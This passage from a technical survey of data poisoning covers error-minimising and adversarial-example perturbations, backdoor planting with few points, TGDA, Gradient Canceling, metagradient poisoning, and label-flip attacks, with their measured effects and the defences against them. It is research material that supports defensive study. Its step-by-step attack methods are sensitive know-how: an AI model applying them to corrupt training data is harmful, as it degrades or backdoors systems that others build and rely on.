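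Most of the loss of accuracy came from optimising many images together. In a test with a fully connected surrogate, ResNet-18 was 90 per cent accurate when the attacker perturbed each CIFAR-10 image separately, 80 per cent when the attacker perturbed them in blocks of 100, and 40 per cent with blocks of 4,000.

Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, used the same kind of formula to plant a backdoor with very few poison points. The victim network classified images as trucks or deer, and the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes. Ten optimised, mislabelled images made the network misclassify 72 per cent of striped test images, compared with 21 per cent for ten ordinary striped images, also mislabelled. The 72 per cent rate required the kernel of a finite network already trained on the clean data. With the infinite-width kernel, the rate was only 23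 per cent.

### Simpler ways to perturb everything

Two other attacks from 2021 avoid the bilevel problem. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add error-minimising noise, which is chosen to lower the training loss rather than to raise the test loss directly. They train a surrogate for a few steps, adjust the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss on that image, and repeat until the surrogate makes almost no training errors. A network trained on the altered images soon has a loss near zero, so its gradients are small and it learns little about what the images show. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels, ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 95 to 20 per cent.

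Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, instead train a network on clean data, freeze it, and change each training image to raise that network's loss, as in an evasion attack. The images keep their correct labels. With the same limit of 8 levels, a new ResNet-18 trained on them scored 6 per cent on CIFAR-10, worse than guessing. Under the same conditions, accuracy was 20 per cent with error-minimising noise and 54 per cent with a version of gradient matching adapted to lower overall accuracy.

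On the full ImageNet, the basic method only cut accuracy from 67 to 37 per cent. Pushing all images of each class towards one chosen wrong class cut accuracy to 1.5 per cent. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the basic method pushes too many images towards the same few classes, which makes the perturbations less useful for telling classes apart.

Huang, Ma and colleagues had also tried this kind of noise and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning when each image had its own perturbation. They crafted it with 20 gradient steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for data augmentation, which may explain why their results differed.

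*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026), a systematic review of the kernel attack, compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10 using a pretrained ResNet-50. The kernel attack ranked sixth, reducing accuracy to 55 per cent. Error-minimising noise was the strongest, at 31 per cent, and adversarial examples were the weakest, at 77 per cent. Fowl and colleagues reported 6 per cent for adversarial examples, so the ranking must depend heavily on the victim model and the implementation. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, since *When Priors Backfire* (2026) finds that it makes networks less vulnerable to unlearnable examples.

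The review also reports that crafting took about five hours for the kernel attack and half an hour for adversarial examples. The kernel formula made the hypergradient practical to compute, but methods that don't compute it can do at least as much damage when an attacker can alter every image.

### A shortcut to the label

A common explanation is that the perturbations let the network predict the label more easily than by recognising the object. Suppose the points (1,1) and (2,2) in the line example have 900 extra features, all zero in clean data, and the owner sets each of them to a tenth of the point's label. The model predicts wx plus a weighted sum of the extra features, and its weights all start at zero. Gradient descent fits both points perfectly but ends at w = 0.1, because the extra features together supply nine tenths of each prediction. On clean inputs those features are zero, so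 the model predicts a tenth of the right value.

Huang, Ma and colleagues found that adding one random pattern, unrelated to the images, to every image in each class also kept the network from learning useful features, though stopping training at about the fifteenth epoch avoided this. Another attack changes a single pixel in the same way throughout a class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) found in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that it cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94 to 27 per cent.

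Hapuarachchi and Xiong looked for the shortcut directly by fitting a logistic regression to the perturbed images. It correctly classified 48 per cent of its training set when the images were clean CIFAR-10, but nearly all of it when they carried error-minimising noise or the kernel attack's perturbations, so a linear model could predict the label from the noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

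A shortcut need not be linear, however. One attack adds patterns in which each pixel depends on its neighbours according to a class-specific rule. Logistic regression does no better on these images than on clean ones, but Huang, Styborski and colleagues found that training on them reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11 per cent.

Adversarial examples also seem to work partly like flipped labels. When Fowl and colleagues gave each altered image the label that the crafting network wrongly predicted for it, a new network trained on these images did almost as well as one trained on clean data. The perturbations therefore contain real features of the wrong class, which the poisoned training set pairs with the original label. This would explain why accuracy can fall below random guessing. A network that had only lost a shortcut at test time would have to guess, but features learned under the wrong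 label push its predictions towards wrong classes.

### Recovering the accuracy

Adversarial training is an effective defence. In the line example, a trainer who varies each extra feature by up to 0.1 can erase the noise on (1,1) and halve it on (2,2), so relying on the noise helps the model less. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a VGG19 network this way, varying pixels by up to 4 levels. It reached 83 per cent accuracy on images from the kernel attack, compared with about 85 per cent on clean images.

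*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this by choosing noise that minimises the loss after adversarial training has altered the images. This adds a third level to the optimisation, because the crafting procedure must find the worst alteration before it adjusts the noise and the surrogate.

The collector can also process the images, for instance by removing colour and applying heavy JPEG compression. A third option is self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns features without labels and a linear classifier is then fitted to them. The table gives the percentage accuracy that Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

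| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94 | 90 | 82 | 91 |
| Error-minimising noise | 33 | 89 | 82 | 88 |
| Adversarial examples | 12 | 86 | 81 | 76 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 19 | 34 | 80 | 87 |
| One pixel per class | 27 | 20 | 72 | 88 |
| Class-specific blur | 22 | 49 | 22 | 67 |
| Blur, partly reversed | 10 | 32 | 29 | 43 |

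A collector with a few clean test images can try all of these and keep the best model, so the highest figure in each row matters most to the owner. That figure is at least 86 per cent for the first four attacks. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which blurs each class with its own filter and then partly restores the images with a second filter. It resists the countermeasures best, but the researchers tested it only against existing ones, not one designed to defeat it.

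Recovery was less complete on 100 classes of ImageNet. Adversarial training reached 43 per cent on both error-minimising noise and adversarial examples, compared with 70 per cent on clean images, though to save time the researchers perturbed only a fifth of the images for these two attacks. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its examples reached 74.5 per cent, 21.5 points below training on the originals. Adversarial training may account for part of that gap, because it lowers the clean accuracy in the table by four points.

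Simpler processing can be enough to counter the kernel attack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a study that estimated the linear part of the perturbations and subtracted it from the images, raising ResNet-18's accuracy from 41 to 82 per cent.

### When some of the data stays clean

The damage shrinks quickly if the collector also has unaltered images. In the line example with 900 extra features, adding one clean copy of (1,1) undoes the attack. Fitting that point requires w = 1, which leaves no error for the extra features to reduce.

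Huang, Styborski and colleagues perturbed a random 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of eight attacks. Accuracy was 86 to 88 per cent, compared with 94 per cent on clean data and 10 to 33 per cent when they perturbed every image. Yuan and Wu had also found that partial poisoning caused no large drop in accuracy, but they argue that an owner may still be satisfied if the perturbed images are useless and the collector discards them.

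Adding the perturbed images still raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points over the 77 per cent scored by a network trained only on the clean 20 per cent of the data. *When Priors Backfire* reports smaller gains, and its own perturbations slightly lowered accuracy when they covered 10 to 30 per cent of the data.

The effect depends on which images the owner perturbs, as well as how many. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) perturbed every image in some CIFAR-10 classes and none in the others. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the perturbed classes and was largely unaffected on the others. In face recognition each person is a class, so someone who perturbs all their photographs could be protected even if nobody else does the same. Fowl and colleagues tested this case and cut recognition of the protected people from 86 to 8 per cent. The protection depends on the collector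 having no clean photographs of the same person, such as ones posted earlier or by friends.

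## 2022 onwards: lowering a network's accuracy with a small share of poison points

Attacks that perturb a whole training set lose most of their effect if a fifth of the images stay clean, so an attacker who controls only 2 or 3 per cent of the data needs another way to lower a modern network's overall accuracy. The poison points have to move the network's parameters away from a good model, even though far more numerous clean examples pull them towards one. Making the points useless for training is not enough, because a network trained on the clean data alone would be almost as good.

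Earlier gradient methods had little success at lowering a network's accuracy with a small share of poison points. Back-gradient optimisation barely affected a convolutional network in 2017. MetaPoison's short unrolling worked well against single targets but lowered overall accuracy by only a few points.

### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison points, and the victim follows by training on them. This is the usual bilevel problem, but Lu and colleagues solved it without training the model to its optimum before each move. Their attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), alternates between two updates:

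x ← x − α (∂²L/∂w∂x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∂A/∂w)

w ← w − β ∂L/∂w

The first moves the poison points to raise the attacker's objective A, and the second is an ordinary training step for the victim's model. The expression multiplied by α, including its minus sign, is the total gradient. It has the same form as the hypergradient from implicit differentiation, but the attacker computes it at the current parameters, using conjugate gradients to avoid inverting H. It is called "total" to distinguish it from the direct gradient of A with respect to the poison points, which is zero because A is the loss on clean validation data.

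In the line example, suppose the poison point is at x = 2 and the victim's slope starts at its clean value of 1. This slope minimizes the error on the clean points, so the total gradient is zero and the attacker doesn't know which way to move. After one training step of size 0.1, the slope is 0.2 and the total gradient is 2.49, already close to its value of 2.41 at the optimum.

The victim's training steps matter in the same way for real models. When Lu and colleagues left them out, the attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by only 0.05 percentage points. With 20 training steps for each attacker step, the drop was 2.8 points. Using 20 attacker steps for each training step instead increased the drop to 3.1 points but took ten times as much computation.

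Lu and colleagues also used a generator, a second network that turns a training image and its label into an altered image. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters instead of each image's pixels. One generator can produce thousands of poison points together, so the running time does not grow with their number. Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce its input, which keeps the altered images close to real ones. Without this step, the images did not look like digits and did less than half as much damage to a three-layer network.

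### Results on full datasets

The table shows the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, after the attacker added poison points equal to 3 per cent of the clean points. For MNIST, the earlier gradient attack is back-gradient optimisation, and for CIFAR-10 it is MetaPoison, adapted to the indiscriminate goal.

| Dataset and victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Flipped labels | Earlier gradient attack | TGDA |
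|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

TGDA lowered accuracy the most on every network and roughly doubled ResNet-18's error. It was also far faster than back-gradient optimisation, which places its points one at a time and took 2,153 hours on the MNIST convolutional network, compared with 75 for TGDA. The attack on ResNet-18 still took 162 hours on eight graphics cards. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot of computation and that the drop in accuracy should ideally be much larger than the share of poison points.

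The flipped labels are a weak baseline because Lu and colleagues replaced each label y with 10 − y, which leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, a class MNIST does not have.

Back-gradient optimisation had looked stronger in 2017, when it nearly doubled the error of logistic regression on 1,000 digits. To find out why, Lu and colleagues repeated it and the 2012 attack on SVMs with training sets of different sizes, always adding 3 per cent poison. Both attacks weakened as the training set grew, which confirms that small training sets had made the earlier attacks look stronger.

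The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the victim's architecture and its training procedure, but not the test data. When Lu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the attacker knew the architecture, the results depended on the surrogate model used to craft the poison points. Those crafted on logistic regression lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Poison points crafted on the convolutional network transferred well, and lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, more than those crafted on logistic regression itself.

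The choice of objective also mattered. When the attacker maximised the victim's training loss, including the loss on the poison points, the convolutional network's accuracy rose slightly. A high loss on the poison points can simply mean that the network has not fitted them.

### A cheaper approximation of the Hessian

TGDA spends most of its running time computing the total gradient, because every attacker step requires solving a linear system involving the Hessian. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* replaces that computation with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a method from network training.

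KFAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block of the Hessian using two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices have two million entries in total, and inverting them gives the inverse of the approximate block.

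With the same share of poison points, substituting KFAC into TGDA increased the accuracy drop and reduced the time:

| Victim | Drop with the original TGDA | Drop with KFAC | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

Although KFAC is an approximation, it made the attack stronger. The original attack also approximates the inverse, because it stops conjugate gradients early, and a few steps can leave a large error when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. In a test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, ten steps of conjugate gradients left an error of about 8 per cent in the inverse, compared with less than 1 per cent for KFAC. That test favoured KFAC, which is exact for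 linear models with squared error apart from sampling noise. The poisoning results suggest that KFAC also helps on networks, although a drop of 3 or 4 points is modest.

### Choosing the bad model first

The KKT attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang is called a model-targeted attack because it started from a harmful set of parameters and looked for poison points to produce them. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) described a model-targeted attack that adds points one at a time and retrains the model after each. They proved that the attack approaches the target parameters for convex learners.

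Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the approach to deep networks. They first asked why TGDA did so little damage. Directly changing the parameters of a trained three-layer MNIST network by half their overall size lowered its accuracy by 20 points. TGDA's poison points changed them by slightly more but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Either TGDA was poorly optimised or no small set of poison points could produce the more damaging parameters.

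Their attack, Gradient Canceling, first uses such direct corruption to choose the target parameters w. With w fixed, it then adjusts the poison points to minimise

½ ‖G(w) + Σ g(p, w)‖²

where G(w) is the sum of the clean points' gradients at the target and g(p, w) is the gradient of poison point p. If the result is zero, the clean and poisoned data together exert no pull on the parameters, so a model that reaches w will stay there. No training takes place inside the search.

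Gradient matching also compares gradients at fixed parameters, but it only makes the poison gradient point in a harmful direction. Gradient Canceling also requires the gradients' sizes to match, because the poison points must exactly balance the clean data. With a convex loss, a zero gradient means training will find the target or an equally good minimum. But a network's loss can have many points with zero gradient, so cancelling the gradient at the target does not ensure that training from random weights ends there.

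### How many points a target needs

The line example shows why some targets are out of reach. Suppose the attacker wants a slope of w = −1. Using half the sum of squared errors, the gradient from the clean points is 5w − 5, which is −10 at the target. A poison point with label −2 has gradient x(wx + 2), or

x(2 − x)

at the target. This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1. Moving the point further out does not help, because the target line itself passes through (2,−2), and beyond that the point pulls the wrong way. The attacker therefore needs ten points at (1,−2), and with those the trained slope is (5 − 20)/(5 + 10) = −1. No nine points with this label can produce it.

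A less extreme target needs fewer points. For w = −0.5, the clean gradient is −7.5 and one poison point can contribute at most 2, so four points are enough.

The limit comes from the fixed label. If the attacker could also choose the label, the single point (1,−11) would give a slope of −1. Lu and colleagues prove that least squares has no threshold when features and labels are both unrestricted, so even a tiny share of poison points can produce any target.

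Classifiers do have a threshold, because their labels come from a fixed set. For logistic regression with two classes, the loss on one point is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the model's score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The dot product of the point's gradient with the target w is

−t / (1 + e^t)

This can be arbitrarily large and positive, but it never falls below about −0.28, the value at t ≈ 1.28. A point that the target model already classifies confidently has almost no effect, and one with a score near zero has little effect in the direction of w. Moving a poison point further away cannot overcome this limit.

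Let c be the dot product of w with the average clean gradient at the target. If c is positive, the clean points are pulling the weights back, and the poison points can balance them only if

number of poison points / number of clean points ≥ c / 0.28

This ratio is the reachability threshold, and computing it requires no training. For a two-class linear classifier with no limits on the features, enough poison points to meet the threshold can always produce the target. Limits on the features can only make the target harder to reach.

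The threshold depends on the model's confidence as well as its predictions. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points in which the attacker aims to double the clean model's weights. This changes no predicted class, but it would require poison points equal to 67 per cent of the clean ones.

### Damage below the threshold

Lu and colleagues compared Gradient Canceling with TGDA and an indiscriminate version of gradient matching. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the number of poison points is 3 per cent of the number of clean points. The last two columns show the drop for the target model itself and its estimated threshold as a percentage of the clean points. A threshold of 100 per cent means half the final training set would be poisoned.

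| Dataset and victim | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling | Target model | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 70.9 | 115 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 20.0 | 248 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 21.7 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 108 |

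These thresholds use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found to be the better predictor. The limit they prove for more classes is about four times lower with ten classes and eleven times lower on TinyImageNet. For networks, an attacker who meets the proven limit still may not be able to produce the target.

Consistent with the theory, Gradient Canceling came close to the target model's damage in experiments once the attacker had enough poison points to meet the threshold. But it also did considerable damage with far fewer. On logistic regression, poison points equal to 10 per cent of the clean ones lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points, compared with 71 for the target model. The threshold limits an attacker's ability to reproduce one exact set of parameters, but it doesn't limit the harm that a small share of poison points can do, because another set may be nearly as bad and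 much easier to reach.

Choosing too ambitious a target can therefore waste poison points. Suppose the attacker in the line example has one poison point and aims for w = −1. Gradient Canceling puts the point at x = 1, where its gradient at the target slope most strongly opposes the clean gradient. After retraining, the slope is 0.5. A point at x = 5.85 would have lowered the slope to −0.17, and even the flipped copy at x = 2 would have lowered it to 0.11.

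Lu and colleagues found a similar effect for logistic regression on MNIST when they halved all the target's parameters. This left the target's accuracy unchanged but cut the threshold by more than half. With the same 3 per cent of poison points added, the drop in accuracy nearly doubled, from 23 to 44 percentage points. The original attack had therefore done much less damage than a small share of poison points could do, but an attacker could not identify the best target from the threshold alone.

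The figures in the table also depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who knew the clean data and the architecture and could give the poison images pixel values outside the range of real images. Clipping the values to that range reduced the accuracy drop on MNIST from 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files could achieve at most the lower figures.

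Sever was the most effective of the filters that Lu and colleagues tried. It finds the direction in which the training examples' gradients vary most and removes the examples that stand out along it. Against the unclipped attack, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy drop from 23 to 13 percentage points, but it was less effective when the attacker added more poison points.

They also tested a defence that splits the data among many models and takes a vote, with poison points equal to 0.8 per cent of the clean ones. For the convolutional network, voting among 1,200 models reduced the accuracy lost to the attack from 2.8 to 1.7 percentage points. However, splitting the data lowered clean accuracy from 99.1 to 95.5 per cent, a larger loss than the attack caused without the defence.

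### Replaying a full training run

Gradient Canceling works only as well as the target the attacker chooses. An attacker who can differentiate through all of training doesn't need to choose a target, because the gradient leads towards bad parameters that training can reach. Short unrolling had reduced the computation by leaving out most of the training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) made the full calculation practical for larger models in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, where they call the hypergradient a "metagradient".

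Going backwards through training requires the state at every step, including the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. Maclaurin and colleagues had reduced memory use by running training in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, instead stores a few states and reruns training forwards from them to recover the rest.

For a run of 1,000 steps, it could work as follows:

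1. Train the model once, saving the state at the start of each block of 100 steps.
2. Go to the last block and repeat its training, saving the state every ten steps.
3. Repeat the last ten steps, saving every state, and calculate backwards through them.
4. Delete those states, do the same for the previous ten steps, and continue back to the beginning.

This requires storing about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000. By the paper's formula, training takes about four times as much computation as a single run. In general, if training has T steps and each block is split into k parts, the memory grows with k log_k(T) and the number of training runs with 1 + log_k(T).

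The method computes the exact gradient as long as repeating a step gives the same result, so the attacker must fix the order of the data, the augmentation and every other random choice within a run. In the two-step line example, replaying the first step from the saved slope of 0 gives exactly 0.1, which avoids the error that back-gradient optimisation introduces by reversing steps approximately.

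REPLAY reduces memory use more than computation. Each backward step differentiates through a calculation that already contains a gradient, so it takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues still computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, though not in their poisoning experiment.

### Making the gradient informative

Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradients REPLAY computes for standard training procedures were often infinite or gave no useful direction. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the data, but the attacker has to make a larger one. If the outcome of training changes erratically with the data, the best direction for a very small change may be wrong for a slightly larger one.

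They call a training procedure metasmooth if its outcome changes steadily as the data change. To measure this, they choose a random direction in which to alter the data and train the model three times: on the original data, after one small move in that direction, and after a second move of the same size. For each parameter i, let sᵢ be +1 or −1 according to whether the first move raised or lowered it, let sᵢ′ be the same for the second move, and let dᵢ be the size of its change over both moves. The score is

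Σ dᵢ sᵢ sᵢ′ / Σ dᵢ

It equals 1 if every parameter keeps moving the same way and −1 if every parameter reverses. The calculation doesn't use metagradients, so errors in computing them can't affect it.

In the line example, moving the poison point from 2 to 3 and then to 4 lowers the slope both times, so the score is 1. Moving it from 4 to 6 lowers the slope, but moving it on to 8 raises it again, so the score is −1. Based on the derivative at 4, an attacker would expect a move to 8 to lower the slope by 0.16, but the slope falls by only 0.02.

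Engstrom and colleagues measured the smoothness score for many versions of a small residual network on CIFAR-10, while altering 1,000 training images. Wider networks were smoother, as were those that applied batch normalisation before the non-linear functions rather than after. Scaling down the network's final outputs also made it smoother. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones, and following metagradients raised their validation loss much more effectively.

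This solves the attacker's computational problem by changing the model under attack. A real attacker can't choose how the victim trains, so they have to use the smooth model as a surrogate for an ordinary one.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 (2.5 per cent) of the training images. The victim trained for 12 epochs, which gave 92.4 per cent test accuracy on clean data.

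The attack starts from the original 1,000 images. At each step, it trains a new model on the current data, computes the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, and changes every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on the data in a different order, so the poison points can't adapt to a single training run. MetaPoison had addressed the same problem by using many surrogate models.

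Test accuracy fell by more than 14 points to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean images. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point under the same limit on pixel values.

That comparison is hard to reconcile with the 13.7-point drop that Lu and colleagues reported for Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with a similar number of poison points. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison point be a valid image. The requirement is fair and applied to both attacks, but it may not explain the whole gap, because clipping only about halved Gradient Canceling's effect on MNIST. The victim networks also differed, and a 12-epoch run may stop well before reaching the parameters at which Gradient Canceling has balanced the gradients.

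How each attack treats labels could also matter. In Engstrom and colleagues' attack, a poison point's label can be any valid probability distribution over the classes, so the search can change labels as well as pixels. Lu and colleagues adjusted only the pixels in their experiments. If the baseline kept its labels fixed here too, part of the advantage came from being able to change them. The attacker also replaced images instead of adding them, but this probably mattered little. When Lu and colleagues tried both with Gradient Canceling on MNIST, the results differed by at most 0.25 points.

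The attacker knew all the clean training data and the victim's training procedure, and had 10,000 more images from the same source to measure the damage on. They didn't know the test images or the victim's random seed. The poison images didn't have to resemble the originals, so this is not a clean-label attack, and someone inspecting the data might find them.

To test whether the attack depended on the smooth model, Engstrom and colleagues added the same 1,000 poison points to the training set of a corresponding standard network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. About 70 per cent of the drop in accuracy carried over to a network whose training the attacker had not modified, which is strong evidence that the poison points exploit more than a peculiarity of the smooth network. However, the two networks were closely related. Both trained on CIFAR-10, and they differed in details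 such as pooling type, the position of batch normalisation and the scale of the final outputs. The attack is harder if the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or has only similar data, or if the victim trains for much longer or filters the images first.

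## How crafted points compare with flipped labels

Crafting 1,000 images by replaying full training runs takes a lot of computation, while flipping 1,000 labels takes almost none. The extra computation is worthwhile only if crafted points do more damage than the same number of mislabelled ordinary examples. Many papers on gradient attacks compare the two, but often in a way that favours the crafted points.

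In a fair comparison, both attackers have the same goal, number of points, knowledge and limits on what they may change, and they attack the same model trained in the same way. Random label flips show what careless labelling would do. To measure what an attacker gains by changing features, researchers have to compare crafted points with flips chosen for the harm they cause, because those flips show what an attacker can do with labels alone.

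In the line example, suppose the attacker may add one point. Adding a copy of (1,1) with its label reversed gives a slope of 0.67 and an error of 0.56 on the clean points, while the flipped copy of (2,2) gives an error of 3.95. An attacker who picks between them at random gets an average error of 2.25. The best crafted point with label −2 gives 6.85, which is three times the random average but only 1.7 times the error from the better flip. If the victim discards any point whose feature lies outside the clean range of 1 to 2, the best point with that label is (2,−2), the same as the better flip.

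Gradient attacks on classifiers often start from flipped copies of real examples, so the optimised point rarely does less damage than the flipped copy it started from. Both the 2012 tests on SVMs and the later MNIST tests of back-gradient optimisation measured the gain over arbitrary flips, not over the most harmful ones.

Flipping a label in place also removes a correct example, so an attacker who flips 3 per cent of the labels has an advantage over one who adds crafted points equal to 3 per cent of the training set.

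Clean-label attacks can't be ranked against label flips by the damage they do, because the clean-label attacker doesn't control the labels. An attacker who could mislabel images would put the target in the training set with the wrong label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that flips are stealthier in one respect, because they leave no strange-looking artefacts in the images.

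### Choosing which labels to flip

In 2012, the same year as the gradient attack on SVMs, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published a fast method for choosing which labels to flip in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. Trying every combination is impractical because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The researchers stopped their own exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

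Their method, ALFA, looks for a set of labels that the clean SVM fits very badly but a different SVM could fit well. Training on those labels should then move the model from the clean SVM to the different one. The attacker lists every training example twice, once with its own label and once with the label flipped, and minimises

½‖w‖² + γ Σ qᵢ (εᵢ − ξᵢ)

Here qᵢ is 1 if version i goes into the poisoned training set and 0 if it doesn't, ξᵢ is its hinge loss under the clean SVM, εᵢ is its hinge loss under the new SVM, and γ sets how heavily the losses count. Exactly one version of each example must go in, and the number of flipped versions must stay within the budget. To avoid a combinatorial search, the attacker lets each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, and proceeds as follows:

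1. Train an SVM on the clean data, record every ξᵢ, and set every εᵢ to zero.
2. Holding the losses fixed, find the best values of qᵢ, which is a linear programming problem.
3. Holding these values fixed, train an SVM in which each version counts in proportion to its qᵢ, and record the new losses εᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, usually after 5 to 10 rounds, then flip the labels whose flipped versions have the largest qᵢ.

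In the first round, the attacker flips the labels that the clean SVM predicts most confidently. A simple rule that flips the points furthest from the decision boundary would pick nearly the same ones. In later rounds, the attacker accounts for how the SVM changes in response to the flips, and favours flips that a single new boundary can fit all at once. The whole calculation took about three seconds for 300 examples.

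Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on two-dimensional artificial data with 100 training points, where the attacker could flip the labels of 20 points. The table gives the test error in per cent.

| Boundary between the classes | Kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest to the boundary | Furthest from the boundary | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
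| Straight | RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved | Linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved | RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

The paper concludes that random flips hardly change the error, although they nearly doubled it in the last row. ALFA did far more harm in every case, so a test against random flips greatly understates the harm an attacker can do by controlling the labels.

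On ten real datasets with 200 training examples each, flipping 20 labels was often enough to raise the error of an RBF SVM to 50 per cent, no better than random guessing. On several of these datasets, the error was already 30 per cent or more when hardly any labels had been flipped. With the RBF kernel, small training sets again helped the attacker, as the percentage of labels needed to reach 50 per cent error rose with the size of the training set. With the linear kernel, that percentage stayed roughly constant. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, had proposed an SVM designed to withstand label noise. It resisted random flips, but ALFA still did serious damage to it.

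An attacker can also use hypergradients to choose which labels to flip. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) let each label vary continuously, follow the gradient of the attacker's loss through the SVM's solution, and convert the labels back to +1 or −1 during the optimization. The advantage of crafted points over chosen flips therefore comes from the freedom to change features more than from the use of gradients.

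In an appendix to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried to measure the advantage of crafted points over flipped labels. They adapted ALFA to add mislabelled copies of real points, and found it much weaker than their crafted points, which raised test error by 15 to 20 percentage points despite having to pass more sophisticated filters. They concluded that an attacker who controls only the labels has much less power than one who also controls the features. This is better evidence than any comparison with random flips, though the result depends on how far the filters let crafted points differ from real data.

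### Label sanitisation

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a slower but more direct way to choose flips. The attacker tries flipping each label separately, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that most raises the loss on validation data, and then repeats the process. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, this means training 1,810 models, which is practical for a small linear classifier but not for a large network. The greedy search can miss the best combination of flips, but it is the kind of baseline the 2012 tests lacked.

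The attack targeted a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss on 100 examples, and the results were averaged over ten random splits. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, by 4.5 on Spambase and by 6.0 on distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST. The experiments did not include random flips or crafted points for comparison.

Flips far from the decision boundary do the most damage, but they also stand out, because their neighbours carry the opposite label. The defence uses this to correct labels before training. For each training example, the victim finds the k nearest other examples and the most common label among them. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, the victim gives the example that label.

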